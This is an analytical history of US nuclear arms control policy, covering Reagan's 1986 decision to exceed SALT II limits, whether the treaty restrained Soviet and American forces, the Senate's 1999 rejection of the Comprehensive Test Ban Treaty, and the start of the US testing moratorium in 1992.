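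Even on that measure they found a small excess. According to a December 1985 newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, the Soviet Union had taken steps to dismantle old SS-11 launchers and Bison bombers. It claimed to have converted some other Bisons into refuelling tankers, but the United States refused to take those off the count. In March 1986 Adelman put the excess at the equivalent of about two Poseidon submarines, or roughly 32 delivery vehicles. One American official told the newspaper that the administration's public report on Soviet violations was a "political document" and not a balanced account.

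The Soviet record on the MIRV ceilings was better. Poindexter told Reagan that the Soviet Union was still dismantling MIRVed systems to make room for new ones. In his statement of May 1986, Reagan said that Soviet forces were "within a few launchers" of the ceilings of 820 for MIRVed ICBMs and 1,200 for all MIRVed missiles, though he cited this as evidence that the treaty had permitted a build-up. At the meeting in March, John Whitehead, standing in for Shultz, said that the Soviet Union had shown restraint on numbers and would have an open excuse to drop all limits if the United States exceeded them. Adelman compared the treaty to the tax code, under which a person may not violate any provision.

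Reagan also accused the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. That charge concerned the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which was in force, but he held it against the Soviet Union when deciding whether to keep observing SALT II.

### The decision of 27 May 1986

Shultz wanted to retire two Poseidon submarines when the eighth Trident put to sea in May 1986, to stay within the limits, while Weinberger wanted to keep them and exceed the limits at once. Poindexter proposed retiring the submarines immediately and exceeding the limit with the bomber in November. He admitted that this would "kick the can down the road", but wrote that by November the administration would have better economic and military reasons for exceeding the limits.

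Reagan followed this plan. On 27 May he announced that the United States would retire the two Poseidons, citing their age and the cost of keeping them. He said future decisions about American forces would depend on the Soviet threat "and not on standards contained in the SALT structure". The United States would remain in what he called technical observance until it equipped the 131st bomber near the end of the year, and he would take account of any Soviet change of course before then.

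Reagan replaced the SALT ceilings with a looser promise that, if the threat did not change significantly, the United States would not deploy more delivery vehicles or more ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union. Weinberger, Casey and Attorney General Edwin Meese had favoured an independent American policy of restraint a year earlier. A government study that autumn, in Kraemer and Linhard's *Memorandum From Sven Kraemer and Robert Linhard*, found a unilateral statement strongly preferable to a new agreement with Moscow because it would be easier to change and less likely to raise demands for congressional consent.

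At the Soviet Union's request, the two sides discussed the decision in July in the Standing Consultative Commission, which handled disputes under the SALT agreements. According to *National Security Decision Directive 260*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the American delegation repeated Reagan's offer of mutual restraint, and the Soviet response was negative.

### The 131st bomber

The administration still had to decide when to exceed the treaty's limit. Before the September round of talks in Geneva, Poindexter learned that the bomber might be ready in late October or early November and advised Reagan to wait until near the end of the year. Poindexter wanted to avoid disrupting the talks, a possible summit, the defence budget and the congressional elections, and he saw no significant military disadvantage in waiting.

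In November, the United States could still have stayed within the limit. The Los Angeles Times reported that another Poseidon submarine, the Alexander Hamilton, was due for an overhaul, and that officials had tentatively decided to dismantle at least one submarine instead. Removing one submarine's 16 launchers would have made room for the 131st bomber and the next 15.

Reagan's advisers rejected this course on 25 November. *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, record Weinberger's argument that the Pentagon had made no plans to dismantle more submarines and would need about a year. Alton Keel, the acting national security adviser, pointed out that skipping the overhauls would save $150 million. But the chiefs of the navy and air force now wanted both the submarines and the bombers. Crowe said the submarines would be in overhaul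 for 30 months and make a modest but important contribution afterwards. Shultz had defended the limits that spring but now said "SALT is behind us".

Weinberger also told Reagan that these submarines were of a different type from those retired in May, an error noted in the minutes. When Shultz said at the meeting that the administration would have to explain why it had treated the submarines differently, Crowe replied, "That isn't easy to explain." A memorandum sent the next day, drafted in Poindexter's name but signed by Keel, described two of the submarines due for overhaul as identical to the pair Reagan had retired to save money.

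The date was partly a matter of presentation. The treaty counted a bomber once it left the conversion workshop, so the United States was already over the limit by 25 November, when Weinberger said the aircraft was outside the hangar. The Pentagon instead counted the bomber as deployed when it landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas on Friday 28 November, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. Officials chose that day so the announcement would come before NATO ministers met in December. They had the Defense Department make it so that the step would look like carrying out the May decision, not making a new one.

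The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called the deployment a "major mistake". Congress had passed a non-binding resolution in October urging Reagan to stay within the limits, but its members were divided over the deployment.

An unnamed senior official suggested that the reasons were the deadlock in arms talks since the October summit in Iceland and a wish not to look weak during the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, thought Reagan wanted to strengthen his support on the right. Reagan had announced the resignations of Poindexter and his aide Oliver North a few hours before the meeting on 25 November, so the scandal may have affected the timing, but it cannot explain his original decision six months earlier.

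Reagan's directive of early 1987 called Soviet cheating the "primary reason" for ending observance, and his diary suggests that he meant it. On 25 November 1986 he wrote that the Soviets had regularly violated the agreement and that his decision was "to h—l with them we roll out the plane", as quoted in *Editorial Note*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. But he had made most of the same accusations in December 1985, on the day his spokesman announced that the United States would continue to observe the treaty. By November 1986, the United States could no longer stay within the limits just by scrapping submarines that the navy was ready to lose.

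## Whether SALT II held forces down

The SALT II ceilings had become burdensome by late 1986, but this does not establish that the treaty kept either country's forces smaller. Both governments stayed within the main ceilings, which can be checked against weapon counts. Whether they did so because of the treaty depends on what they would have built without it, and American officials disagreed widely about that.

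### What the counts show

By early 1986 the Soviet Union had used most of the room the MIRV ceilings left it in 1979. *Nuclear Force Operations*, in the Pentagon's annual survey of Soviet forces, *Soviet Military Power*, lists 818 modernised silos for the three MIRVed land-based missiles (the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19) and 336 MIRVed missiles on 20 submarines. The right-hand column below adds up the survey's figures.

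| Soviet weapons | Ceiling | June 1979 | Early 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 608 | 818 |
| Launchers of all MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 752 | 1,154 |
| The same, plus cruise-missile bombers | 1,320 | 752 | about 1,194 |
| All missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,250 | 2,504 | about 2,520 |

The Soviet land-based force was two launchers below its ceiling, and the Soviet total for MIRVed missiles was 46 below, a wider gap than Reagan's statement of May 1986 had implied. In July the British Foreign Office minister Lynda Chalker told Parliament that she knew of no American claim that Moscow had broken the MIRV ceilings (Hansard, 1986). For the United States, the force table in *Nuclear weapons*, by Norris, Cochran and colleagues, confirms a total of 1,190 MIRVed launchers at the start of 1987.

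Both countries made room for new weapons by withdrawing old ones. By June 1986 the Soviet Union had dismantled more than 1,000 missiles and 14 Yankee-class submarines since the early 1970s, and the United States had destroyed eight Polaris submarines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy*. SALT II does not account for all of these withdrawals. *Soviet Military Power* attributes the withdrawal of the Yankees, which began in 1978, to SALT I's separate limits of 62 modern submarines and 950 submarine missiles. SALT I had expired in 1977, so Moscow was already keeping to an agreement that no longer bound it. The Soviet navy did not scrap the Yankees, and converted some of them to attack or cruise-missile submarines.

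Meanwhile, each side had added about 2,000 warheads since 1982, according to *Forgoing SALT*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office (Dombey, 1986). The treaty allowed this. For example, the first ten American MX missiles, with ten warheads each, replaced three-warhead Minuteman missiles, which added 70 warheads without changing any SALT count.

The ceilings could still reduce warheads in particular cases. When the navy gave up two Poseidon submarines for one Trident in 1986, it lost 32 missiles with ten warheads each and gained 24 with eight each, a net loss of 128 warheads.

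### The ceiling the Soviet Union never met

The Soviet Union still exceeded the overall ceiling of 2,250 by about 250. This was the only one of the four ceilings that would have required it to cut its total rather than limit additions.

The Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had exceeded even the treaty's initial ceiling of 2,400. On that view, a government that promises to observe a treaty should scrap weapons on the treaty's schedule, as though it were in force. Dombey did not hold Moscow to that schedule, which was to start only when the treaty entered into force. Her projections set the Soviet limit at 2,504, the number Moscow declared in 1979, because the Soviet Union was retiring old systems to stay near it.

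Reagan had promised only not to "undercut" the agreements, and a state can avoid undercutting a treaty without making reductions that are not yet due. Dombey's reading is therefore better, but it implies that the unratified SALT II only froze the size of the Soviet force, while ratification would have cut it by about a tenth.

### Rival estimates of a world without limits

Most official estimates of the treaty's effect compared Soviet warhead numbers with and without it. In April 1986 a joint estimate by the main American intelligence agencies, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986), put the existing Soviet force at about 10,000 warheads. In September the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff received another assessment, the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Strategic Forces in the 1990s in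 a No-SALT Environment* (1986).

| Source | Soviet warheads within SALT limits | Soviet warheads without them |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Military Power, 1986 | over 12,000 by 1990; over 15,000 by the mid-1990s | over 20,000 by the mid-1990s |
| Director of Central Intelligence, April 1986 | about 12,000 by 1990; probably over 14,000 by 1995 | 16,000 to 19,000 by 1995, if Moscow expanded |
| Dombey, August 1986 | about 15,300 by 1996 | 21,100 by 1996, as an upper bound |
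| National Intelligence Council, September 1986 | about 12,000 by 1990; 14,000 to 15,000 by 1996 | 12,000 to 14,000 by 1990; 16,000 to 20,000 by 1996 with a deliberate effort |

The National Intelligence Council thus expected the limits to make a difference of between zero and 2,000 warheads by 1990. It estimated a difference of 1,000 to 6,000 for 1996, but only because the chairman had told the analysts to assume that Moscow would choose to expand its forces and would see little chance of a new treaty. The analysts themselves thought the forces the Soviet Union could build within SALT were already "more than enough to meet reasonable military requirements".

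Dombey took her upper bound from the CIA's public testimony of June 1985, which projected 16,000 to 21,000 warheads. By the time her study appeared, the intelligence agencies had secretly lowered their projection by a few thousand, partly because they had reassessed Soviet production capacity and supplies of nuclear material. She warned that she did not consider a build-up on this scale any more likely than no change.

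Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, gave the administration's position in June 1986, when he told the House Armed Services Committee that he did not expect the end of SALT to affect the size of either side's forces "in any fundamental way". The Defense Department had just published an estimate that the Soviet Union could have over 20,000 warheads if it broke the limits. The two statements do not strictly conflict, since the estimate described what the Soviet Union could do and Perle was predicting what it would do. But the Pentagon used the estimate to describe the threat and Perle's prediction to defend leaving the treaty.

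The treaty's supporters also picked the numbers that suited them. The Center for Defense Information, a private research group, estimated that by 1990 the Soviet Union could add 4,000 more warheads than the United States could, according to the Los Angeles Times' *REAGAN*. Other supporters argued that Moscow could add more than 6,000 just by loading extra warheads onto its 308 SS-18s, which SALT II limited to ten each. That would mean about 30 warheads per missile. Dombey assumed that the SS-18's successor would carry 14 whether or not the ceilings lasted, an increase of only 1,232. The limit on warheads per missile may also have been weaker than it looked, because the April estimate judged, over some disagreement, that the Soviet Union already deployed some missiles with more warheads than it had ever released in a test.

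American forces would also have changed. Dombey calculated that by keeping its Poseidon submarines and converting more B-52s, for only $1.1 billion, the United States could have about 2,000 more warheads by 1990. That advantage would shrink to about 500 by 1996 unless it bought new weapons. Matching a Soviet force of 21,100 would take 867 more MX missiles, at about $27 billion, or 36 more Trident submarines, at about $94 billion excluding new bases and crews.

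Which side the limits hurt more depended on what people counted and over what period. Holmes calculated that by 1991 the United States would have to dismantle missiles carrying between 1,320 and 2,240 warheads, while the Soviet Union would lose about 558 missiles, only 112 of them MIRVed. The Christian Science Monitor reported that through 1987 the Soviet Union would have to dismantle more weapons than the United States. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1984 that American plans could easily fit within SALT II for another ten years.

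### Money, old submarines and Soviet factories

Tight budgets are one alternative explanation for American restraint. Arkin, Burrows and colleagues recount in *Nuclear weapons* that in 1985 Congress cut the military budget request sharply and limited the MX to 50 missiles in existing silos until Reagan proposed a safer way to base it. Each MX replaced a Minuteman, so deploying it would not have added launchers even without SALT. But Congress also paid for a thirteenth Trident submarine and the last 48 B-1B bombers that year. Spending limits slowed the build-up but did not keep the launcher count below 1,200.

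The retirement of Poseidon submarines owed more to their age than to the treaty. Reagan maintained in May 1986 that the government had long planned to retire the two oldest, in which case the treaty did not force their retirement. But his advisers chose to overhaul similar submarines once they no longer meant to stay within the treaty's limits, so the limits had probably brought forward some retirements by a few years.

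The fear of open Soviet production lines, which Shultz had raised in 1985, is only partly an alternative to the treaty as an explanation for why the United States stayed within the limits. An American official who observed the limits because of that fear must have believed that they were holding back some Soviet production.

American analysts disagreed about whether the Soviet economy would have limited Soviet forces without SALT II. The administration argued that the economy was too weak to support a major military expansion. The Director of Central Intelligence had concluded in April 1986 that economic difficulties alone would not make Moscow abandon major weapons programmes. The September assessment found a limit, but at a much higher force level. To exceed 20,000 warheads by 1996, the Soviet Union would have had to take nuclear material from its other weapons, produce less electricity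 in its nuclear plants, or both.

The best evidence that the treaty itself mattered to Moscow is that Soviet withdrawals of old weapons tracked deployments of new ones. Chalker told Parliament that the number of old Soviet systems removed "relates directly to the number of new systems deployed". The Soviet Union dismantled SS-11 silos as it fielded the SS-25, although it could have kept both. A government short of money might also retire old missiles, but it would have less reason to match each withdrawal to a new deployment. The 818 silos are weaker evidence. Soviet planners seem to have stopped at the ceiling, but the negotiators may have set it at a number the planners already wanted.

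### Congress keeps part of the limit

The House of Representatives responded to Reagan's May 1986 announcement in June, voting 256 to 145 for a non-binding resolution that he should keep to the numerical limits as long as the Soviet Union did. In August it voted 225 to 186 to forbid spending on weapons that would exceed those limits. A Washington Post–ABC News poll in late June found that 61 per cent of respondents wanted the country to abide by SALT II until a new agreement replaced it.

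The Senate would only urge compliance. The Los Angeles Times' *Conferees OK $291.8-Billion Defense Bill* reported that in October negotiators from the two chambers agreed to non-binding language describing continued compliance as the best course for the nation, and that the House side accepted some production of chemical weapons in return. Six weeks later Reagan deployed the 131st bomber anyway.

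Democrats had won control of the Senate by then, and in December 57 senators, ten of them Republicans, asked Reagan to reverse his decision. On 6 May 1987 the House voted 245 to 181 to deny 1988 funds to weapons that violated SALT II, unless the president could verify that the Soviet Union had exceeded the limits (Voteview's *100th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1987)). On 1 October the Senate considered a similar amendment from Dale Bumpers of Arkansas. Its opponents tried to kill it without a direct vote by moving to table it, but lost 44 to 55 (Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 295* (1987)). Both chambers now had majorities for binding limits, but neither was near the two thirds needed to override a veto.

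The two sides made a deal in November, shortly before a summit with Gorbachev. The administration would dismantle the Poseidon submarine Andrew Jackson, with its 16 launchers, and the air force could convert up to 19 more B-52s to carry cruise missiles. The United States was already 23 over the limit and would now be 26 over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Arms Funding Issues Resolved*.

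The newspaper described this as a limit on missile launchers, but the United States must have exceeded the combined ceiling of 1,320, because bombers counted only towards that one. If nothing else had changed since January, the deal left 1,174 MIRVed missile launchers, 26 under the ceiling of 1,200. A year after Reagan renounced SALT II, American forces were thus 2 per cent over one of its ceilings and within the others.

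Les Aspin, who negotiated for the House, said the White House had avoided a law ordering it to endorse SALT, while Congress had won a promise to "stabilize the strategic launcher count". The submarine was the deal's only certain effect, since the air force might not have converted more than 19 bombers that year anyway. The terms lasted only a year. In April 1988 the House voted again, 240 to 174, to require observance. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Force Reagan to Abide by Arms Treaties* reported that no such requirement had ever become law and that both sides expected to repeat the previous year's compromise.

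### Soviet forces after the American breach

On 5 December 1986, a week after the bomber reached its base, the Soviet government announced that it would abide by the treaty "for the time being", though it now had every reason to consider itself free of its limits.

In January 1987 American officials reported that Moscow had launched its fifth Typhoon and fourth Delta IV submarines, and that these could put it over the SALT II limits unless it withdrew other launchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). The Pentagon's figures support this. The count of 1,154 included four Typhoons with 20 missiles each and two Delta IVs with 16 each, so one more Typhoon and two more Delta IVs would bring it to 1,206. The National Intelligence Council had predicted that if Moscow chose to expand and kept its older launchers, it would probably pass the MIRV ceilings in 1987 or 1988.

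The expected surge in warheads did not come in those two years. In December 1988 the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Late 1990s* still put the Soviet force at about 10,000 weapons, the same round number as in April 1986. The Soviet Union kept modernising, however. During 1988 it began deploying a more accurate SS-18, the Blackjack bomber and, in silos, the ten-warhead SS-24, which replaced the six-warhead SS-19. The agencies now expected 12,000 to 15,000 weapons within ten years if Moscow followed its past practice and there was no new treaty.

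A steady total after the American breach counts against the view that SALT II alone prevented an immediate Soviet build-up. It does not show that the treaty had never mattered, because Moscow had said that it would go on observing the limits and may still have been restraining itself during those two years. A warhead total also does not show whether the number of MIRVed launchers passed 1,200, and an estimate from 1988 covers less than half of the period from the breach to July 1991, when the two countries signed START I.

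By spring 1988, Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed in principle to halve their long-range arsenals. Both governments therefore had little reason to pay for extra launchers that the next treaty might require them to destroy.

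## The Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty in 1999

Unlike SALT II, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty reached a vote in the full Senate, which rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. The United States nevertheless continued its moratorium on nuclear testing, and several of the senators who voted against the treaty said they wanted the moratorium to continue.

### Two years without a vote

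Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, a year after signing it. In January 1998 Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to Clinton that the committee would hold no hearings on it until the administration had submitted two other agreements, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and a set of amendments to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The White House hoped that Russia would soon ratify START II, a further treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which would allow the administration to submit the ABM amendments and end the deadlock, but Russia delayed. Clinton's impeachment and the war over Kosovo then took up the first half of 1999, as Daryl Kimball, who directed a coalition of groups supporting the test ban, recounts in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*.

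Clinton later complained that the treaty's opponents had refused to hold a single hearing in two years. Helms's committee had indeed held none, but a subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs held one in March 1998, published as *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and nuclear nonproliferation* (1998).

In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking Helms for hearings and a vote, and he refused. On 8 September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until its leaders brought the treaty to the floor. The Democrats did not know that Senator Jon Kyl and James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, had been lobbying Republicans against the treaty. Kyl later said that by 14 September, 34 senators had agreed to vote against it, enough to block it.

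On 22 September Democratic senators and Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, decided to press for a non-binding resolution calling for a vote on the treaty by the end of March 2000. They thought it unlikely that Trent Lott, the majority leader, would call a vote at short notice, but he did so a week later.

### Twelve days

Lott first offered a vote by 7 October after ten hours of debate. The Democrats bargained for more time and on 1 October accepted a vote as early as 12 October. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* describes the final terms, which provided for 18 hours of debate and let each party's leaders propose one amendment. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on Helms's committee, argued that an open defeat would at least show the public who had killed the treaty. Refusing the offer would probably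 have delayed the vote until the middle of 2001 or later.

Clinton's spokesman compared the Senate's schedule for the test ban with its schedules for earlier treaties. The 1987 treaty eliminating American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the Senate floor, and START I had 19 days of hearings and five on the floor. The test ban had three days of hearings, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee.

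Within a week both parties knew that the treaty would fail. On 8 October Clinton admitted that he did not have the votes and asked for a delay, according to the U.S. State Department's *Clinton Asks Senate To Delay Vote On Nuclear Test Ban* (1999). Lott wanted the request in writing and a promise not to bring the treaty back during Clinton's presidency. Clinton wrote the letter but would not make the promise. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* reported that he feared the promise would restrict him in a diplomatic emergency, while Republicans feared that without the promise he would use the delay against them in the 2000 election.

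On 12 October, 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, asked their leaders to postpone the vote. Lott and Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, tentatively agreed that the Democrats would not seek a vote before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances". But the Senate had adopted the schedule by unanimous consent and needed the agreement of all hundred senators to change it. Helms, Kyl and a few other conservatives refused.

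The Senate had set the treaty aside to pass a farm spending bill, and needed a majority vote to return to it. A tied motion fails, so five of the 24 Republicans who had asked for a delay could still have kept the treaty off the floor by joining the 45 Democrats, but none did. The Senate voted 55 to 45 to proceed, on straight party lines according to the U.S. State Department's *Congressional Report* (1999) of 13 October. The four Republicans who supported the treaty thus helped bring about its defeat by voting to proceed.

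| | For | Against | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 44 | 0 | 1 |
| Republicans | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 51 | 1 |

The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia answered "present." The Senate had not rejected a major security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles in 1920.

### The case against the treaty, and the replies

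The United States interpreted the treaty as a zero-yield ban, which forbids any explosion that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Owens (1999) argued in *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* that nobody could verify such a ban, because a small nuclear test can look like an earthquake or a conventional explosion, and a country that cheats can muffle the shock. Ellis (1999) reported in *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* that Paul Robinson, director of Sandia, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, warned the Armed Services Committee that an "unverifiable zero" might favour countries that kept to it less strictly than the United States.

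Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, conceded that some small tests might escape detection but said these would not matter militarily. Kimball added that designers learn too little from a test below a few hundred tons of TNT equivalent to know whether a hydrogen bomb works. This answers the fear of new hydrogen bombs better than it answers Robinson's concern, since he thought small tests could help with certain other designs. But rejecting the treaty did not remove the problem Robinson described. The United States still refrained from testing, other countries could still test in secret, and Washington gave up the chance to demand on-site inspections.

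The opponents' second concern was the reliability of the American arsenal. Schlesinger testified that confidence in the warheads would inevitably decline without tests, and that the programme for maintaining them by other means would not be fully working for another ten years. Lott and Kyl cited a 1987 report by the Livermore weapons laboratory. It found that a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to correct problems, and that in three quarters of these cases only testing had revealed the problem.

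Kimball answered with a 1996 study by all three laboratories. Nuclear tests revealed fewer than 1 per cent of the roughly 830 defects found in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993. Inspectors usually found faults by taking sample warheads apart. Both sets of figures could be right, because the first counts designs and the second counts individual defects, and a single serious fault can affect every warhead of one design. The 1996 study also does not show whether engineers can trust an untested repair. The physicist Richard Garwin addressed that point before the Foreign Relations Committee, saying that parts remade to their original specifications would be "as good as the day they were first made".

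Both sides quoted the directors of the laboratories. Tarter (1999), the director of Livermore, wrote in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban* that the maintenance programme had "an excellent chance" of success but was "not a sure thing". He noted that Congress and the administration had every year given the programme less money than requested. John Browne of Los Alamos was confident as long as the programme had full support. The day after they testified, the three directors wrote jointly that nobody could guarantee the warheads indefinitely without tests, but that a fully funded programme would maintain the American deterrent. Kimball suspected that they stressed the difficulties partly to protect their budgets. Their testimony conditionally supported the treaty, so a senator who doubted that Congress would keep funding the programme had a reason to vote against it.

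Opponents also objected that the ban had no end date. Owens pointed to the ABM Treaty, which was still restricting American missile defences 27 years after ratification, although the Soviet Union no longer existed. Supporters replied that the test ban allowed withdrawal, and that Clinton had attached six conditions to American membership in August 1995, known as safeguards A to F:

- A and B required a programme to keep warheads safe and reliable, and modern laboratories that could attract and retain scientists.
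- C kept the ability to resume testing if the treaty ceased to bind the United States.
- D and E required better monitoring of the treaty and better intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes.
- F said that the president, in consultation with Congress, would be prepared to withdraw and test if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a weapon type that they considered critical.

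Safeguard F did not oblige a president to withdraw, so a senator could still fear that a president would put diplomacy ahead of a warning from the laboratories. That fear is less persuasive after George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002, which showed that a president could leave a permanent arms control treaty when he wanted to.

The resolution that the Senate rejected included all six safeguards, because Daschle had used the Democrats' one amendment to attach them. Clinton was therefore wrong when he claimed on the night of the vote that the Republican majority had made sure no safeguards could be added, though the schedule did prevent the two parties from negotiating any further conditions.

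### Why the treaty failed

Clinton blamed the defeat on "politics, pure and simple", and some of the treaty's opponents did think in political terms. Senator Bob Smith of New Hampshire, the independent who voted against the treaty, told the Senate on 12 October that a postponement would let the White House claim to have saved it, and that there was "no conservative victory in that". The party-line vote to proceed is the best evidence for Clinton's explanation, since at least 24 of the senators who voted to proceed had said a day earlier that they preferred to wait.

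Both sides cited poor preparation by the White House as one reason for the treaty's defeat. Kimball wrote that the administration never appointed anyone to coordinate support and began serious lobbying only days before the vote. Owens, who was glad the treaty failed, similarly complained about Clinton's lack of effort. In November, more than two years after sending the treaty to the Senate, the administration announced a task force to work with senators on their concerns.

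Many opponents were nevertheless sincere. Richard Lugar of Indiana, a Republican who consistently supported arms control, voted no because he thought the treaty fell below the standard of earlier ones, though he also complained that the Senate had compressed months of work into a few days. Six former defence secretaries wrote to oppose it, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000). The main arguments about testing were decades old, so senators could have a view on them before any hearing, although Clinton treated the early promises to vote no as proof of bad faith.

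More time might have won over some Republicans. Bunn estimated in *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End* that only a dozen or so were irreconcilably opposed to treaty limits on American weapons. In 1997 the Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention after the administration negotiated a long list of conditions with sceptics. But only four Republicans voted for the test ban, so at least 20 of the 24 Republicans who had asked for a delay must have voted against it. Supporters needed another 19 votes and would have had to convert nearly all of these senators, which a year of hearings was unlikely to achieve. Sincere objection was therefore probably enough to deny the treaty a two-thirds majority in 1999. Partisanship better explains why the Senate voted at all when 62 members wanted to wait.

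### A vote lost and a vote avoided

Within hours of the defeat, Clinton promised that "under my presidency" the United States would continue its policy, in place since 1992, of not testing nuclear weapons. The promise covered only his remaining 15 months in office. He also urged Britain, France, Russia and China not to resume testing. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1999), he insisted that the treaty was still on the Senate's calendar. When that Congress ended, the treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, where it remains.

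Helms had argued before the vote that withdrawing the treaty would leave it "effectively dead", as Carter's request had left SALT II. If he was right, Clinton had little to gain from a delay. But a lost vote makes later ratification harder, because it puts senators on record against the treaty, and any who stay in office must publicly change their minds. The defeat also let Lott argue that the signature no longer bound the United States, which nobody could have argued after a postponement. The Senate did not hold another hearing on the treaty until 2016, according to AIP's *Senate holds first hearing*.

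The Senate's rejection of the treaty did less to limit a later president who only wanted to continue the moratorium on nuclear testing, since refraining from tests did not defy the Senate. The U.S. State Department's *Congressional Report* (1999) of 15 October quotes several Republicans who voted against the treaty but still supported the moratorium. John Warner, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, saw "no technical urgency" to resume testing, and Thad Cochran of Mississippi said the moratorium should continue. George W. Bush, then running for president, also opposed the treaty and backed the moratorium. Nagan and Slemmens record that his administration still held both positions in 2002.

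Reagan was also free to observe SALT II after Carter avoided a vote, but when he renounced its ceilings, he had no older national policy to return to and had to devise a looser limit of his own. The two cases differ too much to show that the Senate's action explains the different outcomes. SALT II required the United States to retire more weapons each year, whereas the test ban required it only to continue a testing moratorium already in place. Avoiding a vote gives a president a better chance of ratifying a treaty later, but his ability to keep observing it depends more on how much the country must give up to do so and who else supports the treaty.

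### What people predicted, and what happened

The treaty's supporters made the gloomiest forecasts. Biden told the Senate that the vote was about ending arms control itself (Congressional Record, *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote*, 1999). The morning after the vote, Spurgeon Keeny, president of the Arms Control Association, and Thomas Graham, a former ambassador, spoke at a press conference that the association published as *Damage Assessment*. The Indian analyst Brahma Chellaney welcomed the result and asked why other nations would now move ahead with the treaty (quoted in Cirincione 1999).

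| Prediction in 1999 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Russia and China might resume testing in time (Keeny, Graham) | Neither has announced a test; both deny American accusations of secret ones |
| India and Pakistan would soon test again (Keeny) | Neither has tested since 1998 |
| Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Indonesia and Egypt might eventually test (Graham) | Only North Korea has, starting in 2006; Indonesia ratified the treaty |
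| The Non-Proliferation Treaty might gradually unravel (Graham) | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; the treaty remains in force |
| The ABM Treaty, START II and arms control generally might not survive (Biden) | The ABM Treaty ended in 2002 and START II never took effect; the Senate approved New START in 2010 |
| Other states would not move ahead with the test ban (Chellaney) | Ratifications among the 44 required states rose from 26 to 35; India has still not signed |

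Bolton (1999), then at a conservative research institute, mocked the supporters' "doomsday prophesies", and on testing he was closer to the truth. But some supporters had hedged. Keeny spoke of Russia and China resuming tests "in due course" unless the United States reversed its decision. John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution expected no noticeable effect in the short term, but thought India and China would probably test eventually if nothing changed. Neither man set a date, so their forecasts are hard to disprove, though more than 25 years have passed.

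Most of these forecasts assumed that other governments would take the vote as a sign that the United States wanted to test, but the United States did not resume testing. The predicted events that did happen had little to do with the vote. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty because he wanted missile defences, and North Korea's weapons programme was well under way before 1999.

The vote hurt the treaty's chances of entering into force. Graham said that China had been "explicitly waiting" for American leadership, and China has still not ratified. Russia ratified eight months after the Senate's vote but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

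## The American testing moratorium since 1992

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon on 23 September 1992, in an underground explosion in Nevada called Divider. The moratorium predates the CTBT by four years. It began with a law that Congress passed against the wishes of the George H. W. Bush administration, and most of that law is no longer in force.

### The law that stopped the tests

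The Soviet Union held its last test on 24 October 1990, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. Russia could hardly afford to resume testing, and President Boris Yeltsin hoped to include a moratorium in the arms agreement he signed in Washington in June 1992. George H. W. Bush's administration refused and tested a weapon within days of the signing. By July a test ban amendment had 52 co-sponsors in the Senate, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney disputed the sponsors' argument that an American halt would discourage countries such as Iraq and North Korea from seeking nuclear weapons.

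Safety was the main argument for more tests. Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana said that most American warheads lacked modern protections, such as explosives that are very hard to set off by accident, and that the laboratories needed tests to add them. He believed that all but one of the four or five tests planned for the year served this purpose. An amendment by Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell left room for such tests before ending them altogether. Hatfield offered it on 3 August 1992, on these terms, printed in the Congressional Record:

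- The United States would hold no tests before 1 July 1993.
- It could then hold up to 15 by the end of September 1996, with at most five in any one reporting period.
- Most of the 15 had to involve warheads with new safety features, but each period could include one test of another weapon's reliability and one British test.
- After 30 September 1996 it could not test at all.

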